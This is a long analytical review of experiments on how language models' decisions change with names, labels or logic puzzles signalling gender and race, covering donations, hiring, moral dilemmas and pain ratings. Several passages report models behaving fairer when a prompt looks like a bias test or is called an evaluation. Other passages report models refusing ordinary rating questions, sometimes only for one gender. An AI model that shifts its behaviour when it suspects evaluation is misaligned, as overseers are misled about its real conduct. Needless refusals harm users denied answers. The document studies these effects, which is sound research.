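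For short outcomes such as "Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria", this experiment is more informative than the headline comparison. It gives no reason to expect that a bare name will make an outcome more attractive, and a name could even make it less attractive. However, the result may not apply to the malaria outcome, because the models were choosing donations to a child who still needed help, and Aisha has already been cured.

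### The same story in three places

Raiyan's tenth experiment is the only one that varies both identification and the victim's group. It has three levels of cultural distance from an implied American audience. At each level, models read either a story about one sick child or statistics about children in the region. The named child is Emily in the United States, Katya in Moldova or Rokia in Mali.

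Identification explained far more of the variation in gifts than distance did, with a partial eta squared of 0.241 compared with 0.006 for distance. Partial eta squared is the variation associated with one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor in the analysis explains.

| | United States | Moldova | Mali | United States minus Mali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named child, full story | $4.083 | – | $3.799 | $0.284 |
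| Regional figures | $2.881 | $2.855 | $2.800 | $0.081 |

The identified American child received 28 cents more than the identified Malian child, while the gap between the regional appeals was 8 cents. Identification added $1.20 in the United States and $1.00 in Mali. The interaction was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.002$), so the effects of identification and distance were not additive in this experiment.

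Raiyan attributes the gap between near and far children largely to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the near child and $2.76 to the far one. If the 16 models are weighted equally, that $1.77 difference accounts for only about 11 cents of the 28-cent average gap. Without GPT-OSS-20B, the other 15 models would still have an average gap of about 18 cents. Some of them gave $5 to every child, so others must have had gaps larger than 18 cents.

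Raiyan describes the children's profiles as carefully matched for severity, age and narrative detail. All three children are seven-year-old girls, so age and gender cannot explain the results, but many other details change along with the name.

| | Emily | Katya | Rokia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Small town in Appalachia, United States | Village in Moldova | Village outside Bamako, Mali |
| Appearance | Light brown hair and freckles | Blonde hair and green eyes | Brown eyes and two small braids |
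| What she used to enjoy | Reading, playing with her dog | Drawing, feeding the chickens | Playing with her brother, helping her mother carry water |
| Condition | Severe illness | Severe illness | Severe malnutrition and a treatable illness |
| Weight | 35 pounds | 30 pounds | 28 pounds |
| Text states that the family cannot afford treatment | Yes | Yes | No |

These differences could bias the comparison in either direction. Rokia weighs less than Emily and is explicitly malnourished, so a model that gives more to children in greater need should favour her. If so, a fairer comparison would show an even larger preference for Emily. But Rokia might appear to need less money, because her illness is described as "treatable" and there is no statement in her text that her family cannot pay. The preference for Emily could also reflect a higher expected cost of treatment in the United States, or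 simply the dog.

The experiment therefore shows that, on average, these models gave more after reading Emily's whole story than after reading Rokia's. It does not show that they value American children more than Malian children, and it is even weaker evidence about the two names. Because there was only one child at each distance, the experiment cannot separate any effect of the name "Emily" from the effects of the other details in her story.

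The small gap between the regional appeals is also an unreliable measure of the effect of distance when no child is named. The American figures include more than 500,000 children without adequate healthcare, and the Malian figures include more than three million without enough food. Since gifts in Raiyan's study fell as the number of victims rose, the larger number could account for the 8-cent gap. The apparent increase in the distance gap when models read about a named child may therefore come partly from the stories and partly from the figures.

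The large effect of identification needs similar caution. In this experiment, the introduction invites the model to donate towards "the medical treatment described below". The stories describe a child in hospital whose life is in danger. The regional appeals describe poverty and untreated illness, but don't mention any treatment that a gift would pay for. Models may have given about a dollar less to the regional appeals because the request made less sense. In the eighth experiment, where both versions describe a child receiving treatment, a full story added only about 27 cents.

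Partial eta squared makes identification look roughly 40 times as important as distance, but it depends on how strongly each factor was varied. Measured in cents, the effects were similar in size. Adding a full story to one child's case raised the average gift by 27 cents, and replacing Emily's story with Rokia's lowered it by 28 cents. The comparison is only approximate because the figures come from different experiments, although both used the same models and five-dollar scale. It still suggests that the choice of whom to describe can matter about as much as the decision to describe someone.

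## Experiments that change only the name

Raiyan's Emily and Rokia differed in their homes, illnesses and hobbies as well as their names. A simpler design changes only the name. Researchers put different names on the same job application or request for help and compare the model's decisions. They took the method from field experiments in which employers received identical résumés under different names. Because every version has a name, vividness stays roughly constant, and differences between versions reflect the group effect and name-specific effects.

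### Advice about a named person

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), one of the largest early tests, asked GPT-4 for a number concerning a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle or what starting salary to offer a lawyer. The five kinds of question had 14 variants in total, each with three levels of background information, which made 42 templates. GPT-4 answered each template 100 times for each of 40 names, giving 168,000 answers.

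Names associated with white men generally received the most favourable numbers and names associated with Black women the least favourable. Other models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave similar results. However, only some of the questions concern who gains, since a higher offer benefits the seller but an estimate of someone's chance of winning a chess match benefits nobody.

Adding descriptive details, such as a job candidate's years of experience, widened some gaps and narrowed others. Adding a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value or the candidate's previous salary, removed the gaps in most scenarios. This suggests that GPT-4 was using the name to infer a missing fact, much as Gui and Toubia's simulated shopper filled in missing prices.

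Salinas and colleagues used many first names per group, so their results do not depend much on any one first name. But they gave every Black name the surname Washington and every white name the surname Becker, so the measured racial difference includes any effect specific to those two surnames. The gender difference does not have this problem, because men and women in the same racial group shared a surname.

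### Moral dilemmas with named victims

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4 a story in which a bomb disposal expert can disarm a nuclear bomb only with a code derived from an innocent bystander's stress response. Getting the code means kidnapping and hurting the bystander. GPT-4 rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 7, 20 times per condition. Its ratings were between 6 and 7 when Amanda was the expert and Adam the victim, but between 1 and 2 when Andrew was the expert and Anna the victim.

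That comparison changes the expert's gender and the victim's gender together, so we cannot tell which one mattered. Comparing Andrew hurting Adam with Andrew hurting Anna would isolate the victim's gender. The story also calls Adam "an innocent man", so the names were not the only demographic cue. Because there was only one name for each role and gender, the result cannot be attributed to the names in general, although a gap this large is unlikely to come from quirks of four common names.

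Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, reran the story on six decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. GPT-4's ratings in the two conditions had differed by 4.65 points on average, but the difference in the newer models ranged from 0.00 to 0.88. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, had a difference of 0.40 when it wrote out its answers, so reading probabilities does not fully explain the small differences.

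The same decision models responded more strongly to labels. Perplexity's model rated harassing "a man" to prevent a nuclear apocalypse 2.76 points more acceptable than harassing "a woman", but the difference was 0.28 points in the story with named characters. This comparison can't isolate the effect of using names instead of labels, because the act and the length of the text changed too. The story has also been public since 2024, so it may be in newer models' training data.

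Havinga listed the rating scale in both directions to control for answer order. Reversing the scale moved one model's average rating by 1.70 points, about twice the largest difference in the named story.

The recent evidence on large chat models comes from gender labels alone. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture "a woman" or "a man" to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, with 50 attempts per condition. Six models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable. The gap was large for GPT-5.5 (6.10 for a man, 1.04 for a woman) and small for Claude Fable 5 (5.06 and 4.79). Three other models gave the same rating regardless of the victim's gender or the act. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman.

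The asymmetry that Fulgu and Capraro found therefore persists in several newer models when the question states the victim's gender. It is unknown whether those models would also treat Amanda and Andrew differently.

### Decisions about one person at a time

AgentFairBench tests more ordinary decisions. Morla and colleagues asked models to decide whether to advance a job applicant, approve a loan or escalate a medical case, and to give a score with each decision. They wrote 24 profiles for hiring and 12 for each of the other tasks, none containing demographic information. Each profile appeared under names from six groups (Black, white and Hispanic men and women), with five names per group. Each prompt showed only one person, and three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions in total.

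After correction for multiple tests, the groups differed significantly in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, where white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest-scoring group on a 100-point scale. The typical variation between groups was 16 to 31 per cent of the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0 per cent of applicants with white men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names.

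The direction is less certain than these results suggest. When Claude Haiku reasoned before deciding, Black men's names scored lowest, by 4.54 points. This was the largest gap in the study, but it narrowly missed significance. Lending and triage showed no significant differences, but those tests had half as many profiles and used coarser, five-point scales.

Morla and colleagues checked the hiring result by splitting the profiles into two halves and pooling the prompts. White men's names came last in seven of eight combinations of model and half, and second to last in the other. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a few profiles. Both halves used the same 30 names, though, so peculiarities of the white men's names could produce the same pattern in each. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that five names per group are too few to tell whether the pattern comes from the demographic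 group or from the particular names.

They also corrected a mistake in their own earlier draft that would be easy to make in a study of outcomes. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large as the second, and they took this as evidence of discrimination. But the range of six random numbers is larger than the difference between two, even when all come from the same distribution. If $R_k$ is the range of $k$ scores with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected ratio is

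$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]} = \frac{2.534\,\sigma}{1.128\,\sigma} \approx 2.25$$

Almost all of the apparent discrimination therefore came from comparing six groups. With four groups, the same mistake would make chance variation look 1.82 times as large as the noise.

### Choices between two named people

Experiments in which a model picks one of two named people come closest to forced choice over outcomes. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The names came from lists of 110 men's names, 110 women's names and 110 surnames. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs cancel out.

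In about 30,700 decisions across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. Every model chose women significantly more often than men. The models also chose the first candidate listed 63.5 per cent of the time, so position affected the choice more than gender did.

Swapping the names also puts each gender first equally often, so the two percentages together imply that the models chose a woman about 70 per cent of the time when she came first and 43 per cent when she came second. If the woman had always been listed second, the models would have appeared to prefer men. In probit units, the gender gap is roughly 0.19 and the position effect is roughly 0.35. The gender gap is close to the 0.216 between girls' and boys' names in the invented malaria example, although differences between CVs add noise that the malaria outcomes would not have.

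Balancing the order prevents this mistake, but researchers should still report each order separately. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) notes that averaging can make a model that always chooses the same position look indifferent.

When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A slightly more often (52.3 per cent). When each letter was assigned equally often to candidates who had previously had male and female names, the models chose the two groups equally often, as expected. This is a useful check on the procedure, but it doesn't measure the effect of a name because neither candidate had one.

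Another variation gave pronouns to only one of the two candidates, such as "she/her" after a woman's name. Models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0 per cent of the time, and the pronouns helped both men and women. Vividness alone may not explain this effect, because pronouns may also suggest political views or a type of workplace. Still, a small addition to a description can move choices about half as much as the person's gender does.

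### Choosing who gains and who loses

A model may tend to choose women's names without preferring to benefit women. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* tested which of two names small models chose as the better fit for a sentence, such as one about filling out taxes. The models tended to choose women's names, even though nobody gained from being chosen. A similar tendency could produce part of models' preference for women in hiring.

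The two explanations predict different results when being chosen is bad. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 12 favourable choices, such as who receives a mortgage, and 12 unfavourable ones, such as whom to evict. Each person had a gendered name and a field stating their gender, and every pair appeared twice, with the names and genders swapped the second time. Models chose the woman in 56.4 per cent of the favourable cases and 48.7 per cent of the unfavourable ones.

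If models simply wanted better results for women, they should have avoided choosing women for bad outcomes about as strongly as they chose them for good ones. If they only had a habit of choosing women, the share should have been about the same in both. The actual figures fall between these predictions. Suppose the habit adds $h$ percentage points to the women's share in every case, while a preference for benefiting women adds $g$ in favourable cases and subtracts it in unfavourable ones. Then

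$$h + g = 6.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h - g = -1.3$$

so $h$ is about 2.6 and $g$ about 3.9. By this rough estimate, two-fifths of the apparent preference for women has nothing to do with benefiting them. The calculation assumes that the habit and the preference are equally strong in both sets of scenarios, which may be wrong. Even so, an outcome set that names people only in good outcomes has no way of separating the two.

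Removing the gender field but keeping the names lowered women's share of favourable choices from 56.4 to 54.1 per cent. For ethnicity, Rozado used names from the 200 most common in each of four groups. The models showed a very small overall difference between the groups when given both names and an ethnicity field, and none when given names alone. The two medical scenarios, about triage and an organ transplant, were the only favourable ones without a significant gender difference. They are the most similar to a malaria cure, but they included patients' medical notes, which gave the models a relevant basis for choosing that two bare outcomes would lack.

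### When only the names differ

A side-by-side comparison can make the purpose of a test obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) measured how much this matters by asking 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with medical bills, rent or education. In some prompts, the requests were identical except for the names. In others, each person also had a different story, and the names rotated so that each demographic group appeared with each story equally often.

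When only the names differed, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed too, it did so in 2 per cent of comparisons between races and 28 per cent of those between genders. The average gap between white claimants and each of the other racial groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

Some of this increase is probably noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, ignoring their direction, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out. Dividing money between different stories can add a lot of this variation, which equal splits don't contain. The sharp change in behaviour is more convincing. It also seems specific to demographic groups, because models hardly ever split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for needing help.

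The models may have recognised a test of bias, or they may have treated equal requests equally because that is fair. Either way, it seems safer to compare Aisha's cure and Emily's cure separately with the same bridge than to compare the two cures directly.

The reasons for needing help had much larger effects than the names. People whose problems had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their problems. Among people with a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking, those who had begun to address it received $795 more than those who had not. A small difference in what two outcomes imply about need could therefore outweigh the effect of the names.

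### Why the results point in different directions

The table compares the direction of the effects. A dash means that the row has no relevant result.

| Study | What the model did | Women's names | Minority names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Suggested prices, salaries and chances | Worse | Worse for Black names |
| Rozado, hiring | Chose one of two candidates | Better | – |
| Rozado, favourable outcomes | Chose who would benefit | Better | No clear difference |
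| Morla and colleagues | Scored one applicant | White men lowest in four tests | White men lowest in four tests |
| Lukk, ratings | Rated one request | No clear difference | Slightly better |
| Lukk, rankings | Ranked several requests | – | Slightly worse for Asian names |

The models' release dates do not explain the pattern well. The oldest results in the table are the least favourable to women and Black people, but Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2, released in 2023, favoured both. GPT-4o was among the models that gave women worse numbers in the tests by Salinas and colleagues, but also among those that chose women more often in Rozado's hiring experiment. Those two studies used different tasks and may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

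For gender, the results seem to depend more on the task. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several questions about identical résumés with different names. Models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. Lukk describes an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues that found the same split in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. A model may treat a salary question as a request to predict what employers pay, and women are paid less on average. This would also explain why giving GPT-4 a previous salary removed most of the gap.

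Forced choice between outcomes is more like selecting a candidate than estimating a salary, so a preference for women's names seems more likely than one for men's. But in a study reported by The Register (2025), six mid-sized open models chose between equally qualified men and women for jobs advertised in India, and favoured men overall. The study's prompts gave a job description but not two full CVs, and its models were smaller than most of Rozado's, so it is unclear why the results differ.

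The evidence on race is weaker. Lukk's models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants on a five-point rating scale, but ranked the two groups about equally. Asian claimants gained 0.05 points in the ratings and fell 0.067 places in the rankings. These effects are very small, and their reversals are much less striking than the one between hiring women and paying them.

The choice of names may matter more for race. Salinas and colleagues took the names that Gaddis's respondents recognised best, and the best-recognised Black names tend to belong to children of less educated mothers. Lukk used names from Elder and Hayes's ratings instead. If models respond to social class, the names from Gaddis should make Black people's results look worse. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so testing this would mean running both lists through the same experiment.

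### How many names a group needs

The error that comes from using only a few names can be estimated. Suppose that name-specific effects within a group have a standard deviation of $s$ and that a study draws $n$ names at random for each group. The names alone then give the difference between two groups a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

If $s$ were 0.2 probit units, one name per group would give a standard error of 0.28, larger than the 0.19 gender gap in Rozado's hiring experiment. Five names per group would reduce it to 0.13, and 110 names would reduce it to 0.03. One name per group therefore cannot support a claim about the group unless the difference is very large. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) put 12 men's and 12 women's names on each of 60 résumés, which would give a standard error of about 0.08.

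However many names an experiment uses, it cannot measure the effect of adding a name without an unnamed version for comparison. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) is a partial exception, as it compared résumés under various names with a nameless control. Adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified applicant and raised one Claude model's score for a well-qualified one. A name might make a model's judgement more extreme in both directions, but two models and two résumés are too few to tell. The effect could also be quite different in a sentence like "a seven-year-old is cured of malaria", which is ordinary without a name, whereas an employer would find a nameless résumé odd.

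## Experiments that convey the same group by label, name or puzzle

Labels convey a group more clearly than names do, so a researcher might use them to estimate how much a name's ethnicity or gender matters. Names for the same groups could give a different result, mainly because, as discussed earlier, a label may prompt a careful response that a name does not. Several studies that convey the same group in more than one way give some evidence on whether this happens.

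### From labels to logic puzzles

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each. Three annotators marked which option was better for one person in each dilemma, regardless of what was right. In one dilemma, a teacher who sees a friend and colleague bullying students can report it or stay silent, and staying silent is better for the bully.

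Each model first answered a neutral version with no demographic information. The label version then listed the gender and race of four people, A to D, and told the model to assume that one of them was, for example, the bully. The puzzle version replaced the list with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", which together had only one solution. A model that solves the puzzle has the same information as one that reads the labels. On the hardest puzzles, every model identified people's gender and race correctly at least 91 per cent of the time, so misidentification explains little of the results that follow.

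Shafiei and colleagues compare each decision with the model's own neutral decision, using three measures:

- **Favor** starts from the dilemmas in which the neutral decision went against the person. It is the percentage of these in which the model switches to the option that benefits the person.
- **Against** starts from the dilemmas in which the neutral decision benefited the person. It is the percentage of these in which the model switches away.
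- **Net** is Favor minus Against.

Suppose a model's neutral decisions benefit the person in 40 of 100 dilemmas. When the prompt makes the person a Hispanic woman, the model switches in her favour in 6 of the other 60 dilemmas and against her in 8 of the 40. Favor is 10 per cent, Against is 20 per cent and Net is −10. Yet she now benefits in 38 dilemmas instead of 40, a drop of only 2 percentage points. With 6 switches in each direction, she would benefit as often as before, but Net would still be −5.

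Moving from labels to hard puzzles raised Against by 4.4 percentage points and Favor by 0.9, on average over 13 models. The models' neutral decisions benefited the person in about a third of the dilemmas, so these increases amount to roughly 1.5 more switches against the person and 0.6 more in the person's favour per hundred dilemmas. A decision against the person can be the right one, because in 64 of the dilemmas the person plays a bad role, such as the bully.

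Shafiei and colleagues call this pattern performative compliance. In their view, models act fairly when a label makes a question resemble a fairness test, and less fairly when they must infer the group. They argue that an unrelated disturbance, such as a longer prompt, would have raised both rates equally. But a disturbance that caused equal numbers of switches in each direction would raise the Against rate about twice as much as the Favor rate, because the Against rate has a base about half as large. The observed ratio is nearly five to one, so such a disturbance could explain only part of the asymmetry.

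The results for individual groups are harder to reconcile with a loss of fairness. The table gives the average Net for each.

| | Labels | Hard puzzles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
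| White | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.9 |

Every group did worse with puzzles than with labels, including men and white people. The gap between women and men narrowed from 2.3 to 1.8 points, and the gap between white and Black people widened from 0.9 to 1.3. Hispanic people lost the most, but their gap with white people grew by only 2.1 points, which by a rough calculation is no larger than its standard error. On average, the drop was slight and the gaps between groups hardly grew, so labels and puzzles would have given similar group effects in this experiment.

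Refusals are better evidence that labels make some models cautious. Command-R7B gave no usable answer to 91.3 per cent of the questions with labels, but answered nearly all of those with puzzles. Gemma 2 9B left 12.4 per cent unanswered with labels and 5.8 per cent with hard puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, leaving none unanswered with labels and 9.4 per cent with hard puzzles. Net excludes unanswered questions, so it does not capture this caution, and the averages above exclude Command-R7B.

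### From labels to names

In an appendix to the same study, first names replace the labels. The pool has 75 names, five for each combination of three genders and five groups. It includes the four names from the malaria example, with Emily and Connor as white names and Aisha and Omar as Muslim ones. The table shows Net averaged over all the groups. The last column comes from a test, run on six models, that combined the names with a puzzle unrelated to gender or race.

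| Model | Labels | Hard puzzles | Names | Names and unrelated puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R7B | +18.7 | +8.2 | −15.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +8.6 | +3.4 | −18.8 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.8 | +0.2 | −27.1 | – |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −4.9 | −15.5 | −22.3 | −14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.1 | −2.1 | −8.3 | −1.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.5 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
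| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | +1.0 | −7.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.7 | −10.2 | −4.3 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.7 | +3.6 | +5.1 | – |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.4 | +1.5 | +9.4 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.8 | +1.2 | +4.4 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.7 | −3.3 | +9.2 | – |

Net was lower with names than with labels in 9 of the 14 models. Fourteen coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 42 per cent of the time, so the direction is not well established. But some of the falls are very large, and the average change without Command-R7B was −8.6 points, compared with −3.5 for hard puzzles.

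Names and puzzles moved Net in the same direction in only 8 of the 14 models, so a model's response to puzzles does not predict its response to names. Net rose by 2 points for GPT-OSS-20B with puzzles and fell by 25 with names. Shafiei and colleagues nevertheless take the name results as support for the puzzle result.

### Why the table leaves the confound open

Each figure in the table is an average over all the groups, compared with a neutral version that has no names. In the terms of the malaria example, averaging over a balanced pool cancels the gender and ethnicity terms, leaving roughly the naming effect plus the effect of anything else that changed in the prompt. A figure of −17.5 therefore doesn't show whether Gemini treated any group worse than another.

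At least three explanations fit a fall like Gemini's:

- A name may itself make the model less likely to choose the option that benefits the person, whichever group the name suggests.
- Labels may prompt protective behaviour that names do not.
- The model may treat some of the named groups worse than it treats whoever it imagines in the neutral version. The average would then fall even if only a few groups did badly.

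The most useful addition would be Net for each of the 15 combinations under names, next to the same figures under labels. If Net fell for Black and Muslim names but not for white ones, group effects would be the likely cause. If it fell equally for all of them, group effects would be unlikely, but either adding the name or removing the label could be the cause. If Net then recovered in a version with both a label and a name, the missing label was responsible, and if it stayed low, the name was. Results for each of the 75 names would also show whether a few unusual names account for much of the fall.

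Even this breakdown would be flawed, because the names and labels don't always convey the same group. The pool uses Riley and Jordan for white non-binary people, but a model may read those names as a man's or a woman's. It also lists Guadalupe as a Hispanic non-binary name, while Young and Matthews use it for a woman.

Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that a name alone has such a large effect. When *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* removed the names from résumés, the models' preference for women almost disappeared, and scores did not otherwise change. If names in general raised or lowered the models' judgements, removing them should have changed the scores of men and women alike. However, scoring a résumé is a different task from resolving a dilemma.

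The last column of the table gives more direct evidence. In this test, the four people had names from the same pool, and the puzzle concerned their favourite numbers and letters. Gemini's Net was +10.4, almost the same as with labels. This version and the names-only version both lack labels, yet they differ by 28 points, so neither the names nor the missing labels can explain the difference by themselves.

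Wording may explain some of the shift in Net after the switch to names. On 20 of the dilemmas, Shafiei and colleagues tried three other phrasings of the question that asks the model to assume who the person is. Gemini's Net was −7.4, −24.8 and +7.4. GPT-OSS-20B's was −30.7, −36.4 and −29.2, although it was close to zero on the full set with both labels and puzzles. The smaller set of dilemmas may account for part of these differences, but rephrasing the question seems able to move Net about as far as the switch to names did.

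Shafiei and colleagues included the unrelated puzzle to test whether the effort of solving a puzzle caused the original shift. For three small models it probably did, since the unrelated puzzle reproduced 85 to 100 per cent of the shift. For Gemini and DeepSeek it reproduced only 33 and 19 per cent, and Shafiei and colleagues conclude that hiding the label was the main cause in those models. But the unrelated-puzzle test also hides the label. If hiding the label were enough to weaken Gemini's protective behaviour, Net should have fallen in that test as well. The conclusion holds only if names prompt the same protective behaviour as labels, in which case a study that uses names would avoid the problem.

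### Do labels hide bias?

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotyping, gives an example in which a name works like a label. A model refuses to answer a question about someone described as "Muslim" or called Mohammed, but gives a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day. Names like Mohammed appear in many published bias tests, so models may have learned to refuse such questions when they include one. A less familiar Muslim name might not lead to a refusal.

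Young and Matthews tested whether models show a bias with names that they do not show with labels. They asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decide on opioid treatment, describing each patient with either a label such as "a 38-year-old Black woman" or a name. They expected models to rate pain lower when the name suggested a non-white patient, as some doctors do, but did not find this. In their larger study, 17 model configurations assessed 50 published cases with labels and with names. The average pain rating was higher for Black patients than for white ones in 15 configurations with labels and in 12 with names, but the median differences were only 0.03 and 0.02 points.

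Only six differences remained significant after correction within a configuration, all of them from labels and all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than white men's when the prompt stated the group. With names, the difference was 0.140 but not significant. The medical case determined most of each rating, which left little room for a group effect. Pronouns also revealed the patient's gender in the version with names. Still, if labels had been hiding a strong bias against Black patients, some sign of it should have appeared with names.

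Earlier results from Tamkin and colleagues are consistent with this. Across 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a visa, Claude 2's preference for women, non-binary people and non-white people over white men was smaller with names than with labels but was in the same direction. The labels seem to have added to a preference for groups that often face discrimination rather than concealed a preference against them.

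It is still plausible that models answer differently when a question resembles a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a betting task involving donations. That bias came from the models' own values and did not involve demographic groups. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for shifts in measured gender bias. Common bias tests look different from the rest of a model's training text, so a model could learn to answer them differently without recognising that it is being tested.

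The hypothesis predicts that models with more safety training will shift more when a label disappears, because they have more protective behaviour to lose. Shafiei and colleagues scored each model's safety training from 1 to 3 using public documents, and found that models with higher scores shifted slightly less. The score is crude and the relationship is weak, so this is only modest evidence against the hypothesis.

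### Agreement between cues that describe the user

The two largest comparisons of names and labels, both from January 2026, describe the person who is talking to the model. They help show how far different cues agree, but a user named Aisha who asks for advice is in a different position from a child named Aisha whose cure is one of two options.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They conveyed the user's race and gender through first names, labels or earlier conversations, and also used African American English as a cue for race. They calculated correlations between changes in the answers, relative to the answer given without a cue.

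The model's responses to different lists of names for the same racial group correlated almost perfectly, at about 0.99. Correlations between different kinds of cue were lower: 0.84 between names and labels, about 0.7 between earlier conversations and the other cues, and about 0.49 between African American English and the other cues. The model's responses therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on which names represented the group.

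Labels also separated the groups more than names did. With labels, the changes for Black and white users correlated at about 0.89, compared with 0.99 with names. Tonneau and colleagues found that average outcomes for the two groups were usually nearly equal when names conveyed the group, but often not when labels or dialect did.

They examined nine combinations of model and task, and in eight of them at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions. The same was true of gender. With so many prompts, however, even a small difference can be significant. The reversals also include dialect and earlier conversations, so the count does not show how often names and labels disagreed. A single cue gave a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Names rarely differed from the majority on race and never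 did on gender.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested seven models on 1,666 questions. The tasks included giving advice, judging who was at fault in a quarrel, checking medical claims and writing about political issues. Names and labels each appeared either in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, or in the user's message. Two more cues were earlier conversations, one type written by people and the other by a language model.

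The answers under all six cues correlated very highly, between 0.91 and 0.96. This is weak evidence that the cues have similar effects, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, without subtracting the answer given without a cue. A model that recommends a high salary for a surgeon and a low one for a cashier will do so under every cue, which produces a high correlation even if the cues have quite different effects. Tonneau and colleagues removed this shared variation, which is probably one reason their correlations are lower.

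The conclusions about groups differed far more than the correlations suggest. Weeber and colleagues tested for significant differences by gender, race and age in each of eight tasks, which made 24 combinations. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the group, but in only one when a name appeared in the system prompt. Part of that contrast may come from the cue's position, since they believe later text has more influence. Human-written conversations, which they consider the most realistic cue, produced differences in nine combinations.

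Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated group as a request for a personalised answer. Someone who mentions being 60 before asking about a symptom probably wants the model to consider their age. This explanation does not apply to "a seven-year-old Arab girl is cured of malaria", where the label describes the beneficiary and nobody is asking for advice. Labels may therefore exaggerate group differences less in an outcome set than in conversation.

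### Using a label in place of a name

A label could stand in for a name if the two produced group differences in the same direction and in a known proportion. The direction seems fairly likely to match when models make decisions about other people. Claude 2 and most of the models that rated pain showed group differences in the same direction with both cues, though the differences were often small. Shafiei and colleagues could test this on many more groups and models, but they don't break down their published results for names by group.

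A bigger problem is that Tamkin and colleagues' results suggest researchers can't estimate the effect of names by multiplying the effect of labels by a single recognition rate. That calculation assumes the two effects differ only because models sometimes fail to recognise a name's group. With labels, Claude 2 favoured Black people over white people in almost every kind of decision. With names, that advantage was no longer statistically significant, although the other non-white groups' advantages over white people still were.

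Names also introduce errors that labels cannot. In Young and Matthews' smaller study, Gemma 3 12B, when given names, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Nearly all of this gap came from Greg Baker, one of the two white men. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than him on average, but only 0.010 points higher than the other white man, Todd Walsh. A test with labels would not have shown this difference between the two men, and a researcher who used only Greg Baker would have mistaken it for a group effect.

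An error in the proportion can badly distort the estimate of a naming effect. In the invented malaria example, subtracting the label's 0.390 from the name's 0.588 left 0.198 for the name itself. If the model overreacts to the label and the name conveys only half as much group effect, or 0.195, the name itself would account for 0.393, about twice the estimate. A label can still hold the group constant while a name is added, but an experiment has to use names to measure the group effect they introduce.

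## How to balance or randomise names in an outcome set

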